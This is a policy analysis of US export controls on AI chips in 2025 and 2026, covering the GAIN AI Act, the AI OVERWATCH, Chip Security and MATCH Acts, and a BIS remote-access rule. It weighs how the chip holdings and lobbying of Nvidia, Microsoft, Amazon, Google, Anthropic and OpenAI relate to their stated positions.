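Chinese companies legally held about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the five largest American owners had received all the American chips among these, their combined fleet of about 14 million H100-equivalents would have grown by less than 7%. Priority would have mattered more if exports were about to increase, and by December the White House was considering sales of the H200, an Nvidia chip better than any Chinese one.

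Amazon and Microsoft, the two hyperscalers that reportedly backed the bill, also faced constraints other than chip supply. Brookings quoted Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, as saying in October that the bottleneck might be power. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said her company had been short of space or power rather than chips. Priority access to chips does little for a company that lacks the space or power to run them.

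The exemption was probably worth more to them. Microsoft needed American approval to send Nvidia chips to the UAE, where it planned to invest $15.2 billion, according to Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025). Under the November bill, a trusted company would no longer have needed a licence for such shipments, while a UAE-owned cloud company still would have. The exemption would also have helped Google, Amazon, Oracle and any other American company with data centres in countries where chip shipments still required licences. Meta could have used it for its own data centres, but it had no cloud business to expand.

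Anthropic stood to gain indirectly, as it had under the Diffusion Rule, from lower rents and weaker foreign competition.

### Support on and off the record

Most of what is known about the companies' positions comes from a Wall Street Journal article of 13 November 2025 that relied on unnamed sources. Reuters summarised the article in *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025), published by Business Recorder, but could not immediately verify the Journal's report.

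The article described Microsoft's support as public. Gerry Petrella, who runs Microsoft's American public policy, told a conference in October that the policy looked "really positive", according to Fudzilla's *Amazon and Microsoft backs chip limits as Nvidia gets squeezed* (2025), which retold the Journal's story. Microsoft then declined to comment, so the only evidence of its support is Petrella's remark and the Journal's account.

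The evidence on Amazon is weaker. The Journal's sources said that officials at Amazon's cloud unit privately told Senate staff they supported the bill. The evidence that Anthropic supported it also comes from those sources, although such support would fit the company's public campaign for tighter export controls.

Nvidia openly opposed the bill, warning that it would restrict global competition for advanced chips. The company spent nearly $3.5 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, compared with $640,000 in all of 2024, though not all of that went toward this bill. Google and Meta had taken no position, according to the Journal.

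The table shows holdings at the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Company | Holdings | Predicted effect | Position | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 owned | Gain, mostly from the exemption | None stated | Journal report |
| Microsoft | 3 to 3.5 owned | Gain | In favour | One public remark; Journal report |
| Meta | 2.31 owned | Small gain | None stated | Journal report |
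| Amazon | Just over 2 owned | Gain | In favour, privately | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic | 1.19 rented | Small gain | In favour | Unnamed sources |
| Nvidia | Little beyond unsold stock | Loss | Against | Public statements |
| AMD | Unknown | Loss | None known | None |

### Microsoft's two answers

In February 2025 Microsoft called the Diffusion Rule a "gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector", according to TechRadar's *Microsoft warns Trump against ‘strategic misstep’ in AI race* (2025). Eight months later Petrella welcomed a different chip restriction. Microsoft was the second-largest owner of AI chips throughout, so its rank can't explain the difference. Its fleet more than doubled during 2025, though, and a defender of the simple claim could argue that this growth made Microsoft keener on restrictions.

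A better explanation is that Microsoft hardly changed its mind. In February it wanted to remove the Diffusion Rule's caps but keep the requirement for secure data centres. In May its president, Brad Smith, asked the Senate Commerce Committee to end the limits on Tier Two countries and allow exports to data centres run by trusted providers, according to a hearing summary by Tiber Creek Group (2025). By November the GAIN AI Act contained almost exactly what he had asked for. Under the Diffusion Rule's 7% limit, a company with 3 million H100-equivalents could have put 210,000 of them in one Tier Two country, while under the new bill a trusted company of that size could have put up to 1.5 million there.

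Smith had also wanted companies like G42, Microsoft's partner in the UAE, to be able to qualify for trusted status, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Microsoft President Hopes US Builds on AI Chip Deal With UAE* (2025). The bill reserved that status for American companies, so it would have protected Microsoft from foreign competition more than he had requested.

Amazon seems to have followed the same path. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia Urge Trump to Revise Chip Export Curbs* (2025) reported that its chief executive urged the administration to reconsider the Diffusion Rule on the same day as Microsoft's president. Amazon probably stood to lose under the rule, so its opposition is what one would expect.

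Business interests therefore explain both companies' positions well. The Diffusion Rule limited their own expansion, while the GAIN AI Act limited Nvidia's sales to China and made their expansion easier. A principle that Microsoft stated in February also explains its positions. It said it supported keeping advanced AI technology from adversaries, which is consistent with wanting to sell to Poland and the UAE but not to China.

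This is still the clearest support so far for the conditional claim about rivals' costs, since two of the largest chip owners reportedly backed a restriction that put its costs on others. But the part of the bill that helped them most reduced the rules they faced. Companies often support fewer rules for themselves, which is little evidence of whether they want more rules for competitors. The main loser, Nvidia, was also more their supplier than their rival, though Amazon's own chips compete with Nvidia's.

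The two companies' views on the September text would have been a cleaner test, because that version restricted sales to China and did not exempt American cloud providers, but neither company has a known position on it. Petrella spoke in October, the month Banks revised the bill, and it is unclear which version he meant.

### Google and Meta stay silent

Google owned more AI chips than any other company and stood to gain from the exemption, but it took no position on the bill. Meta, which owned slightly more chips than Amazon, also took no position. If large holders back restrictions that favour them, both companies should have supported the bill.

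Google and Meta may have stayed silent for reasons other than opposition. They would have received the benefits either way, so they could leave the lobbying to Microsoft and Amazon. Speaking up also meant annoying the White House and Nvidia, which had roughly 80% of the AI chip market. No single feature separates the two supporters from the two silent companies. Google needed priority less because it designs most of its own chips, but Amazon designs chips too. Meta had no cloud business abroad, but Google did.

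The conditional claim correctly predicts the position of every company that took a side, but it doesn't predict which companies would take one. Of the four largest chip owners, two supported the act and two stayed silent, and one of the supporters is known only from unnamed sources. That is too little evidence to show that large holders as a group favour restrictions on others.

### Left out of the defence bill

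The Senate passed its defence bill on 9 October 2025 with the GAIN AI Act in a package of amendments that leaders considered uncontroversial, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The House bill had no equivalent, so the two chambers had to negotiate whether to keep the measure. By 20 November White House officials were urging members of Congress to reject it, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025).

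Huang came to Washington on 3 December, the same day Bloomberg reported that negotiators had left the measure out. *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, Transport Topics' reprint of the story, describes this as a win for Nvidia and a loss for Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers. Nvidia kept almost no AI chips for itself, but it had the White House's support.

In February 2026, after meeting Dario Amodei, Warren said she and Banks were preparing a "re-work" of the GAIN AI Act, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). The new bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would temporarily ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, whether or not Americans wanted to buy them.

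## Chip sales to China and the export-control bills of 2026

Congress took up the AI OVERWATCH Act after the Trump administration began letting Nvidia sell better chips to China. That bill and two others, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, were headed for inclusion in the next defence bill, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department added a rule on renting chips remotely. Most of the direct costs of these measures fall on companies that sell chips or chipmaking tools, and on foreign buyers. American cloud companies would bear less of the cost, and two of the measures also give them an advantage over foreign competitors.

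### From the H20 ban to the H200 licence

In April 2025 the administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay under earlier limits. In July it changed course and, S&P Global reported, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences. The government was also to receive part of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that the Constitution forbids export taxes and that a statute bars BIS from charging for licences.

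In December 2025 the administration said it would also allow sales of the much more powerful H200 and its AMD counterpart, the MI325X, and collect a 25% tariff on them. According to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026), BIS put this into effect in January 2026 by moving both chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters had to certify, among other things, that their Chinese customers screened users to keep the Chinese military from using the chips. China could receive at most half as many of each chip as American buyers did.

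Khawam put that ceiling at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, about twice the expected output of Chinese factories in 2026. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but does arithmetic at the same speed. Sales at the ceiling would therefore have nearly doubled the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025.

Beijing had told companies to avoid the H20, and it paused their H200 orders. It later gave some large companies conditional approval, reportedly on the understanding that they would also buy Chinese chips. American licence terms caused delays too, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in February that Nvidia "must live with" them.

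### Nvidia's argument about Huawei

Jensen Huang has argued since at least May 2025, when he called the export controls a failure, that they help Nvidia's Chinese competitors. Chinese developers who can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which can spend the revenue on better chips. As more programmers write software for Huawei's chips, switching back to Nvidia becomes harder, and Huawei can eventually compete for customers in other countries. David Sacks defended the H200 decision on similar grounds. According to Khawam, Sacks thought it was better to have Chinese AI run on American chips than to push China into building its own, because this gives Washington some leverage.

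Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of Chinese companies' AI compute by the end of 2025, which lends the argument some support. But a larger share of a restricted market doesn't show that Huawei can replace what Nvidia would have sold. That depends on whether Huawei could make more chips than it sells. If it could, each Nvidia sale may take a customer from it, but if it already sells everything it can make, Nvidia's chips add to China's total.

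Huawei seems to have been short of chips in 2026. In June, Feith (2026), a witness before the Senate Banking Committee, cited an estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips that year. The estimate for American companies was about 6.9 million, or 43 to 111 times as many. In other testimony, Feith said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times in 2027. Feith supports tighter controls, but Chinese developers also complain that they lack compute.

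China's behaviour complicates both sides' arguments. If Beijing protects Huawei's market whatever Washington does, American chip sales can't deprive Huawei of customers. But Beijing would hardly need to protect Huawei unless Nvidia's chips threatened it. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, told state media in January that the purpose of importing chips was "to catch up better", which is roughly what opponents of the sales fear.

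Some opponents of the sales exaggerate their scale. FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a summary by an advocacy group that supports the bill, warns that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Three million is more than three times the number of chips the January rule allowed.

Huang's argument is therefore weak for 2026 but could become stronger if Huawei learns to make many more chips. That depends largely on Huawei's access to chipmaking equipment, which is the subject of the MATCH Act.

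### What Nvidia spent and what it stood to gain

Nvidia could have made as much as $50 billion selling AI chips to China over the following year, according to *Nvidia Comes Out Swinging as Congress Weighs Limits on China*, an article from the time of the GAIN AI Act debate. The government also had money at stake, since a 25% tariff on sales of that size would bring the Treasury $12.5 billion.

CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (1 December 2026) reported that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had helped run a campaign of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's sales to China. He worked partly through the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he had long been a board member. The article describes the campaign as unusually aggressive, with Nvidia portraying restrictions proposed by Republicans as the product of left-wing paranoia.

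The $10.5 million is hard to confirm. In *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, Pritchard (2026) found that Nvidia's own team reported $4.97 million of lobbying in 2025, but Pritchard could not trace about $3.7 million of the CBS total. Nvidia had spent nearly $3.5 million by the end of September 2025, so it must have spent about $1.5 million in the last quarter, when the GAIN AI Act failed and the White House approved the H200. Even the larger total is only about two cents for every $100 of possible sales to China.

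Critics have also blamed Nvidia for a series of posts attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act, though nobody has proved that it was involved. In January 2026, shortly before a House committee voted on the bill, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked it within two days in strikingly similar words, and two of them made the same typing error. Brian Mast, the Republican who wrote the bill, accused Huang of using "paid minions". Khawam notes that the publication which documented the posts found links between several accounts and a public relations firm but did not identify who had paid, and that Nvidia has not confirmed any connection.

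### Huang's Senate testimony

Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He told its chairman, Tim Scott, that he believed, to his regret, that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) described this as his first public acknowledgement of something he had long denied. Nvidia had earlier mocked as tall tales two of the smuggling cases that Anthropic cited in defence of the Diffusion Rule.

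Many of the questions concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under American investigation for diverting chips to China. Huang had an undisclosed relationship with one of its executives. He said he learned of the investigation in 2024, and that Nvidia later discovered Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to inspect some of the chips in its data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

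Huang argued that Nvidia follows the export rules but can't control what happens to its chips further down the supply chain. Senators from both parties were unconvinced. Elizabeth Warren said that Huang had spent years increasing profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senators also raised the possibility of subpoenaing Nvidia's directors (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

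If Nvidia really can't track its chips after a sale, the case for requiring them to transmit their location is stronger. Smuggling also weakens the argument about Huawei, because Chinese buyers would have little reason to risk smuggling Nvidia's chips if Huawei could supply enough good ones. However, Nvidia could fairly reply that smuggling shows the limits of a ban, since China gets some of the chips anyway and nobody checks who uses them.

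### The AI OVERWATCH Act and its two time limits

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026. The version it approved divides chips into two groups. For the group that includes the H200, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before licensing a sale to China or another country of concern, or 60 days during the summer recess. Congress could then block the sale by passing a joint resolution, which the president could veto.

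Mast's bill copies this procedure from the law on arms sales. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 such resolutions under that law, and none has stopped a sale. Khawam thinks the informal talks before an arms sale matter more, because the State Department generally waits if a senior committee member objects. The same practice might develop for chips, but the bill doesn't guarantee it.

The bill would require officials to refuse every licence for more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line. The same ban would cover any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that met the lower thresholds for processing power, so Nvidia could not design another chip to fall just below the ban's limits. The bill would also cancel existing licences. Officials could not issue new ones until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China in AI, and the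 performance thresholds would stay fixed for at least 24 months after that.

Jim Banks introduced a Senate version on 30 April with Warren and four other senators. It would add to the 30-day notice a certification that the buyer would not support a foreign adversary's military or intelligence services, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). Officials would also have to certify that the sale would not make the chips harder for American customers to get, a requirement that preserves part of the GAIN AI Act.

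Accounts of the bill disagree about its review period. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) reported that senators had shortened the review from two years to 18 months. But the article it links to, *Tech* (2026), which Banks's office republished in July, applies those figures to the ban on Blackwell-class chips. That makes more sense, since no other account describes a review nearly that long.

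| Version | Notice to Congress before a licence | Ban on the most advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| House committee, January 2026 | 30 days, or 60 in the summer recess | Yes, with thresholds fixed for at least 24 months after the strategy |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | 30 days | Yes |
| Amendment to the Senate defence bill, July 2026 | Required, but reports do not give a reliable length | 18 months, cut from two years |

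Nvidia and AMD would lose the most under all three versions. The House and Senate bills would also let trusted American companies send chips to friendly countries without some of the usual licences, as the last version of the GAIN AI Act did. Khawam lists the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle among those that could qualify.

### Tracking chips and blocking chipmaking tools

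The Chip Security Act would require advanced AI chips to include technology that verifies their location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March, according to American Compass, a conservative policy group.

One possible way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a message, the chip returns a digital signature that only it can produce, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves less, because the chip could be far away or on a poor connection. The method could help show that a chip is still in Singapore but not which company there is using it.

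In June, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a version as an amendment to the defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It called for outside experts to help assess such technology and for a report to Congress within 210 days.

Chipmakers would have to build or adapt location-tracking technology, and their honest customers would have to accept being tracked. Six companies that already track sensitive shipments wrote to support the bill in June (Perlo, 2026, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*). They are better placed than most supporters to judge whether tracking would work, but they could also gain business from it.

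The MATCH Act is aimed at the machines that make chips. American, Japanese and Dutch companies dominate this market, and a Chinese factory denied an American machine may be able to buy a similar one from the other two countries. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the text put before the committee in April, sets out a timetable for closing that gap:

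- Within 90 days, officials would list the equipment that China can't make for itself and the Chinese factories that produce advanced chips.
- Diplomats would ask allied governments to stop selling the equipment to China, and to refuse the factories other supplies and repairs.
- After 240 days, with one possible extension of 60 days, officials would either certify that all the allies had complied or name those that hadn't.
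- The United States would then apply its own controls to equipment from the countries it had named. It could claim authority over any foreign machine containing even a trace of controlled American content.

The United States could lift these controls once an ally adopted equivalent ones, and the act would expire after five years. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers would lose sales in China. American toolmakers would face some new limits too, but foreign competitors could no longer take the Chinese orders that American companies had to turn down. The act's term for this aim is "a level global playing field". For the American toolmakers, it is a fairly clear case of raising rivals' costs, although only to the level of their own.

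Nvidia's interest in the MATCH Act is harder to predict. If Nvidia is worried about Huawei, it should welcome a law that would make it harder for Huawei's suppliers to produce chips, especially if Nvidia could still sell in China. But together with the OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act would undermine Nvidia's best argument against a ban, because Huawei would be less able to replace the missing chips. Nvidia has no known position on the MATCH Act apart from those of its trade associations.

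### The ITI letter and Anthropic's resignation

On 3 September 2026 the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington trade association whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, asked the Senate and House Armed Services Committees to remove all three bills from the defence bill. ITI argued that the bills would hurt American dominance in world markets. Five days later, Curi reported that Anthropic, which supports all three bills, was leaving ITI over its efforts to block them.

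An ITI spokesperson confirmed the reason, called opposition to the bills the members' "broad consensus position" and said that "our membership is aligned". Anthropic's departure shows that not every member agreed, and the company had stayed a member for months while Dario Amodei campaigned for a chip ban.

The letter shows even less about members who stayed and made no statement of their own. A company that opposes the bills can let the association speak for it, and one that doesn't care has no reason to object. A company that mildly supports them may still decide that ITI's work on taxes or trade is worth the dues, so only one that strongly supports them is likely to leave.

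A hypothetical example shows why silence is weak evidence of opposition. Suppose a member is equally likely to oppose the bills, support them or be indifferent, and that all opponents, all indifferent members and 80% of supporters stay silent. The chance that a silent member opposes the bills is then 1 / (1 + 1 + 0.8), or about 36%, up from 33% before the letter.

ITI had also opposed the GAIN AI Act, calling it "overly broad" in a letter of 8 September 2025 (ITI, 2025). Microsoft and Amazon, both long-standing members, reportedly supported a later version that autumn. These positions don't clearly conflict, because ITI was writing about the September text, which lacked the exemption for American cloud companies. Still, members can't be assumed to share the association's view of every version of a bill.

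Some companies also have much more influence within an association than others. NVIDIA's *Public Policy Engagement* (2025) says that membership, even on a board, doesn't mean Nvidia agrees with an association "on any issue". That is reasonable, and it should apply to Google and OpenAI too. However, if CBS News is right about Teter, Nvidia was helping to direct the lobbying of at least one such group. An association's letter is better evidence about the members who worked on it than about those who only pay dues, but nobody has reported who worked on ITI's letter.

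Huang publicly opposed the OVERWATCH Act, so Nvidia's position is evident without the letter. The table shows each company's chip holdings at the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Company | Holdings | Predicted effect of the three bills | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 owned | Probable gain, mostly from the cloud exemption | None of its own known; ITI member |
| Microsoft | 3 to 3.5 owned | Probable gain, mostly from the cloud exemption | None known |
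| Amazon | Just over 2 owned | Probable gain, mostly from the cloud exemption | None known |
| OpenAI | 1.74 rented | Small gain | ITI member; its views on chip exports have changed over time |
| Anthropic | 1.19 rented | Small gain | In favour of all three; left ITI |
| Nvidia | Little beyond unsold stock | Loss | Against the OVERWATCH Act; ITI member |

Anthropic would gain mainly from weaker Chinese competition. The effect on its rent would probably be small. If American buyers had received all 900,000 H200s that the January rule would have allowed China, the extra supply would have equaled less than 7% of the American production that Feith cited for 2026.

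But OpenAI and Google compete with the same Chinese developers, and neither is known to have left ITI. Google also had a cloud business that could use the exemption and about four times as much compute as Anthropic. If large holders back restrictions that favour them, Google had at least as good a reason as Anthropic to leave. Anthropic's long-standing alarm about Chinese access to powerful AI explains the difference better than its chip holdings do. Amodei has compared selling the chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", a position that would be awkward to hold while Anthropic was paying an association to lobby for the sales.

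### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The earlier controls dealt mostly with where chips were shipped, but a Chinese company can rent a cluster in Malaysia and train a model over the internet without importing any chips. At Huang's hearing, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against the practice in mid-November, and it took effect on November 19. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

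The main provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will rent "significant" compute to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s (15,800 TPP each), which would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, but a Chinese developer could apparently still rent clusters below the threshold from several unconnected data centres.

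The rule applies to chips already abroad if their owner later starts renting them to Chinese companies. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, or by 17 February 2027, to keep serving them. The rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, though early news coverage wasn't always clear about this. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described the rule as covering data centres in embargoed countries.

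A second provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks chips sent there are especially likely to be diverted. It exempts sales to qualifying companies if they or their parent company are headquartered in the United States and the seller reports the shipment.

The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after the Commerce Department promised to do so. The repeal removed the old controls on exporting the weights of large closed models.

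### Whom the American exclusion helps

Take two companies that each order 10,000 H100s for a data centre in Malaysia, one American and one Malaysian. The American company can have its chips as soon as Nvidia ships them. If the Malaysian company waits three months for a licence, and could have rented out the chips at $2 an hour, it loses

10,000 chips × 2,160 hours × $2 ≈ $43 million

in revenue, and it may lose its customers to the American company next door. BIS could also refuse the licence. European and Japanese cloud companies face the same risk in these five countries, so the exclusion protects American clouds from all their foreign competitors, most of which have nothing to do with smuggling.

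Treating American companies differently makes sense for security because American courts and regulators can reach them more easily. But an American headquarters is only a rough sign that a company won't rent chips to the wrong customer.

Unlike the Diffusion Rule's 7% allowance, the exclusion doesn't grow with a company's chip holdings. A new American cloud company with no chips can use it on the same basis as Microsoft, though large American owners will probably benefit most in dollars because they build the most abroad. Meta and other companies that build data centres for their own use also benefit. The exclusion covers end users as well as the companies that receive the chips, so it may also help OpenAI and Anthropic if they rent chips in these countries.

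The limit on serving Chinese customers also applies to the hyperscalers' data centres, so a hyperscaler that rents large clusters in Southeast Asia to Chinese developers could lose more revenue from them than it gains from the exclusion. American cloud companies with few Chinese tenants would probably gain, but the effect on the rest is unclear. Nvidia would sell fewer chips to foreign clouds, but American clouds may buy the same chips to serve the same customers. Anthropic and OpenAI would gain if Chinese developers had less compute to train on.

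None of these companies has a known public position on the rule, so the rule isn't yet evidence for or against the claim about large holders. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advised affected companies to consider raising concerns directly or through trade associations. Companies that use an association will again reveal little about their own positions.

### The bills in late 2026

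The three bills had more political support than the GAIN AI Act did. By July, senators had put them into a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill. In August, three conservative groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, wrote to House Republican leaders asking them to keep the measures in the final law. Semafor reported that the White House opposed the bills, although Curi reported that it had given senators technical help with the text. TechNet, an association that included Nvidia in 2025, was more cautious than ITI. TechNet's policy director, O'Bagy, agreed that the government should keep the most advanced technology from adversaries but urged Congress to be careful about how to do it.

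The defence bill was stuck for other reasons. Senate Democrats voted against opening debate on 14 July because they objected to the war with Iran and to the bill's cost. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only got through committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In a column on 17 November, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, the former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) was still urging Congress to leave the chip measures out.

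Two weeks later Huang admitted the smuggling, which gave the bills' supporters a new argument, but Congress had little time left to act on it. The Banking Committee wants to question Lutnick next, on 17 December, and has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't come.

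## OpenAI's changes of position on chip exports

Companies differ in many ways besides their chip holdings, so it is hard to tell from comparing them how much the holdings influenced their positions. Following one company over time removes some of those differences. OpenAI is the most useful case because it asked for strict controls on China in 2025, reportedly went quiet in October 2026, and reportedly backed new limits less than four weeks later. Over the same period, its compute grew severalfold, Nvidia became one of its big investors, and the White House began to intervene in its model releases.

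### Documents and unnamed sources

The evidence for OpenAI's positions varies a lot in quality. The autumn 2026 entries in the table are based on a trade association's letter and press reports.

| Date | OpenAI's position | Evidence | What had changed since the previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Wanted "strict export controls" on China, possibly wider ones | OpenAI's submission to the White House | Starting point |
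| May 2025 | Urged Washington to champion chip exports | Senate hearing | Little |
| October 2025 | Left chip controls out of its main requests | OpenAI's letter to the White House | Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI |
| June 2026 | Wanted stronger export controls, without naming China | OpenAI's federal framework | OpenAI's fleet had more than quadrupled during 2025; Nvidia invested $30 billion |
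| September 2026 | Belonged to a trade association that opposed three chip bills | The association's letter | The White House limited a model release; Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion for an Ohio data centre |
| October 2026 | Had stopped pressing for limits | Unnamed aides and lobbyists, quoted by Politico | Little |
| November 2026 | Backed the effort in Congress | A Bloomberg report | The midterm elections; the Nvidia scandal |

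The March 2025 submission is best known for its plan to loosen the Diffusion Rule for friendly countries, but it also proposed stricter controls on China. Lehane wanted to keep the existing chip controls and suggested extending them to chips for large-scale inference (running a finished model) and to components for making AI chips. Nvidia's H20, which suits large-scale inference, was still on sale in China at the time. The submission also proposed public support for anti-smuggling technology built into the hardware. OpenAI went quiet about the three bills that Congress took up in 2026, although parts of them resemble these proposals.

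In May 2025, executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and AMD told a Senate committee that the US should promote AI chip exports to stay ahead of China, according to The Standard's *AI execs say US must increase exports improve infrastructure to beat China*. This is consistent with the March submission, in which OpenAI favored sales to nearly everyone except China, but it suggests that OpenAI was never mainly a campaigner for restrictions.

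In its October 2025 letter to the White House, OpenAI asked for general permission for "deemed exports" during safety tests in chemical, biological and nuclear fields (Lehane, 2025). A deemed export happens when someone in the United States shares controlled technology with a foreign national, so a laboratory testing whether its model could help make a nerve agent may need a licence before a foreign employee can take part. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*, cites the letter as a sign that OpenAI's position was softening, because OpenAI asked to loosen some export rules, but the request did not concern chip sales.

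The October letter left out export controls, which had been one of five main topics in March. Its four topics were manufacturing, energy, the workforce and national security, and the national security section dealt mostly with safety testing and government use of AI. Lehane was now most worried about China's advantage in electricity, because China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States had added 51. Congress was debating the GAIN AI Act at the time.

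The same thing happened the following spring. On 26 May 2026, Lehane (2026) wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress about a government compute reserve, which he compared to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. The letter mentions neither China nor export controls. A week later, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) urged policymakers to "strengthen export controls, close known loopholes" and invest in computing infrastructure. It called America's lead in compute a "frontier safety strategy".

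Taken literally, this is a request for tighter controls, and "known loopholes" would naturally include smuggling and remote rental. The framework doesn't mention China at all, so the omission may have more to do with its focus on domestic safety rules than with chips. But the sentence is of little use to a senator trying to pass a bill, because it doesn't name a country, chip or bill.

Politico's report of 20 October is the only direct evidence that OpenAI went quiet. Stan, whose publication had not independently verified the story, described its sources as congressional aides and lobbyists with direct knowledge of the company's position. One aide said OpenAI's officials had been "with us" and that their position was now "a bit more fuzzy". The aide also complained that "silence is doing Nvidia's work for it". The aide probably hoped to end the silence by telling a reporter this, which is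 a reason for some caution about how complete the silence was.

Noam Brown, a senior research scientist at OpenAI, posted a news story about the company's changing stance on chip sales to China in a company Slack channel and asked, "What is our policy on chip exports?" Policy leaders replied in the channel, according to The Information's *How Nvidia Uses Its Soft Power to Influence Customers and Shape Policy*. Brown's question suggests that the policy was not very prominent within the company.

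By 13 November, OpenAI was supporting the effort in Congress to limit China's access to AI chips, according to Bloomberg, as cited in Seyfferth (2026), *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China*.

None of OpenAI's documents from these two years argues for selling advanced chips to China, but they differ in how much they discuss export controls and how specifically. OpenAI's support for controls therefore faded, perhaps to nothing, and then returned, which is a smaller reversal to explain than a switch to opposition and back.

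### The growth in OpenAI's compute

OpenAI's chip fleet more than quadrupled in 2025, and its public support for restrictions became vaguer over roughly the same period. This doesn't fit the theory that larger holdings make a company more supportive of restrictions, under which OpenAI's support should have grown steadily. The opposite theory, that companies lose interest in restrictions as they grow, explains why OpenAI's support faded but not why it returned.

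OpenAI's chip holdings have only grown, so they can't easily explain why its position changed and then changed back. The last change also happened too quickly for growth in holdings to explain it. Some forecasts had OpenAI's fleet roughly quadrupling in 2026. At that pace, it would have grown by a little under 10% in the 24 days between the Politico story and 13 November.

The conditional claim fits OpenAI's record slightly better. OpenAI stood to gain slightly from keeping chips out of China throughout the period, and if anything stood to gain more in 2026, when chip rental prices were rising. The claim matches OpenAI's position in March 2025 and November 2026, but it predicts stronger support in the months when OpenAI reportedly gave none.

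### Nvidia's investment and guarantee

OpenAI also had more to lose by annoying Nvidia. In February 2026 Nvidia completed a $30 billion equity investment in OpenAI. In August Nvidia agreed to be the only chip supplier at an Ohio data centre that OpenAI will lease, and to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase, according to Stan.

These two sums shouldn't be added together. The $30 billion is an investment, nearly twice OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025. The $105 billion is the most Nvidia might have to pay under a residual-value guarantee. Typically, the guarantor promises that an asset will still be worth a set amount at a set date and makes up any shortfall. Suppose Nvidia had guaranteed a value of $50 billion and the asset turned out to be worth $30 billion. Nvidia would then owe $20 billion. OpenAI benefits even if Nvidia never pays, because lenders are more willing to finance a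 site when a very rich company covers part of the risk.

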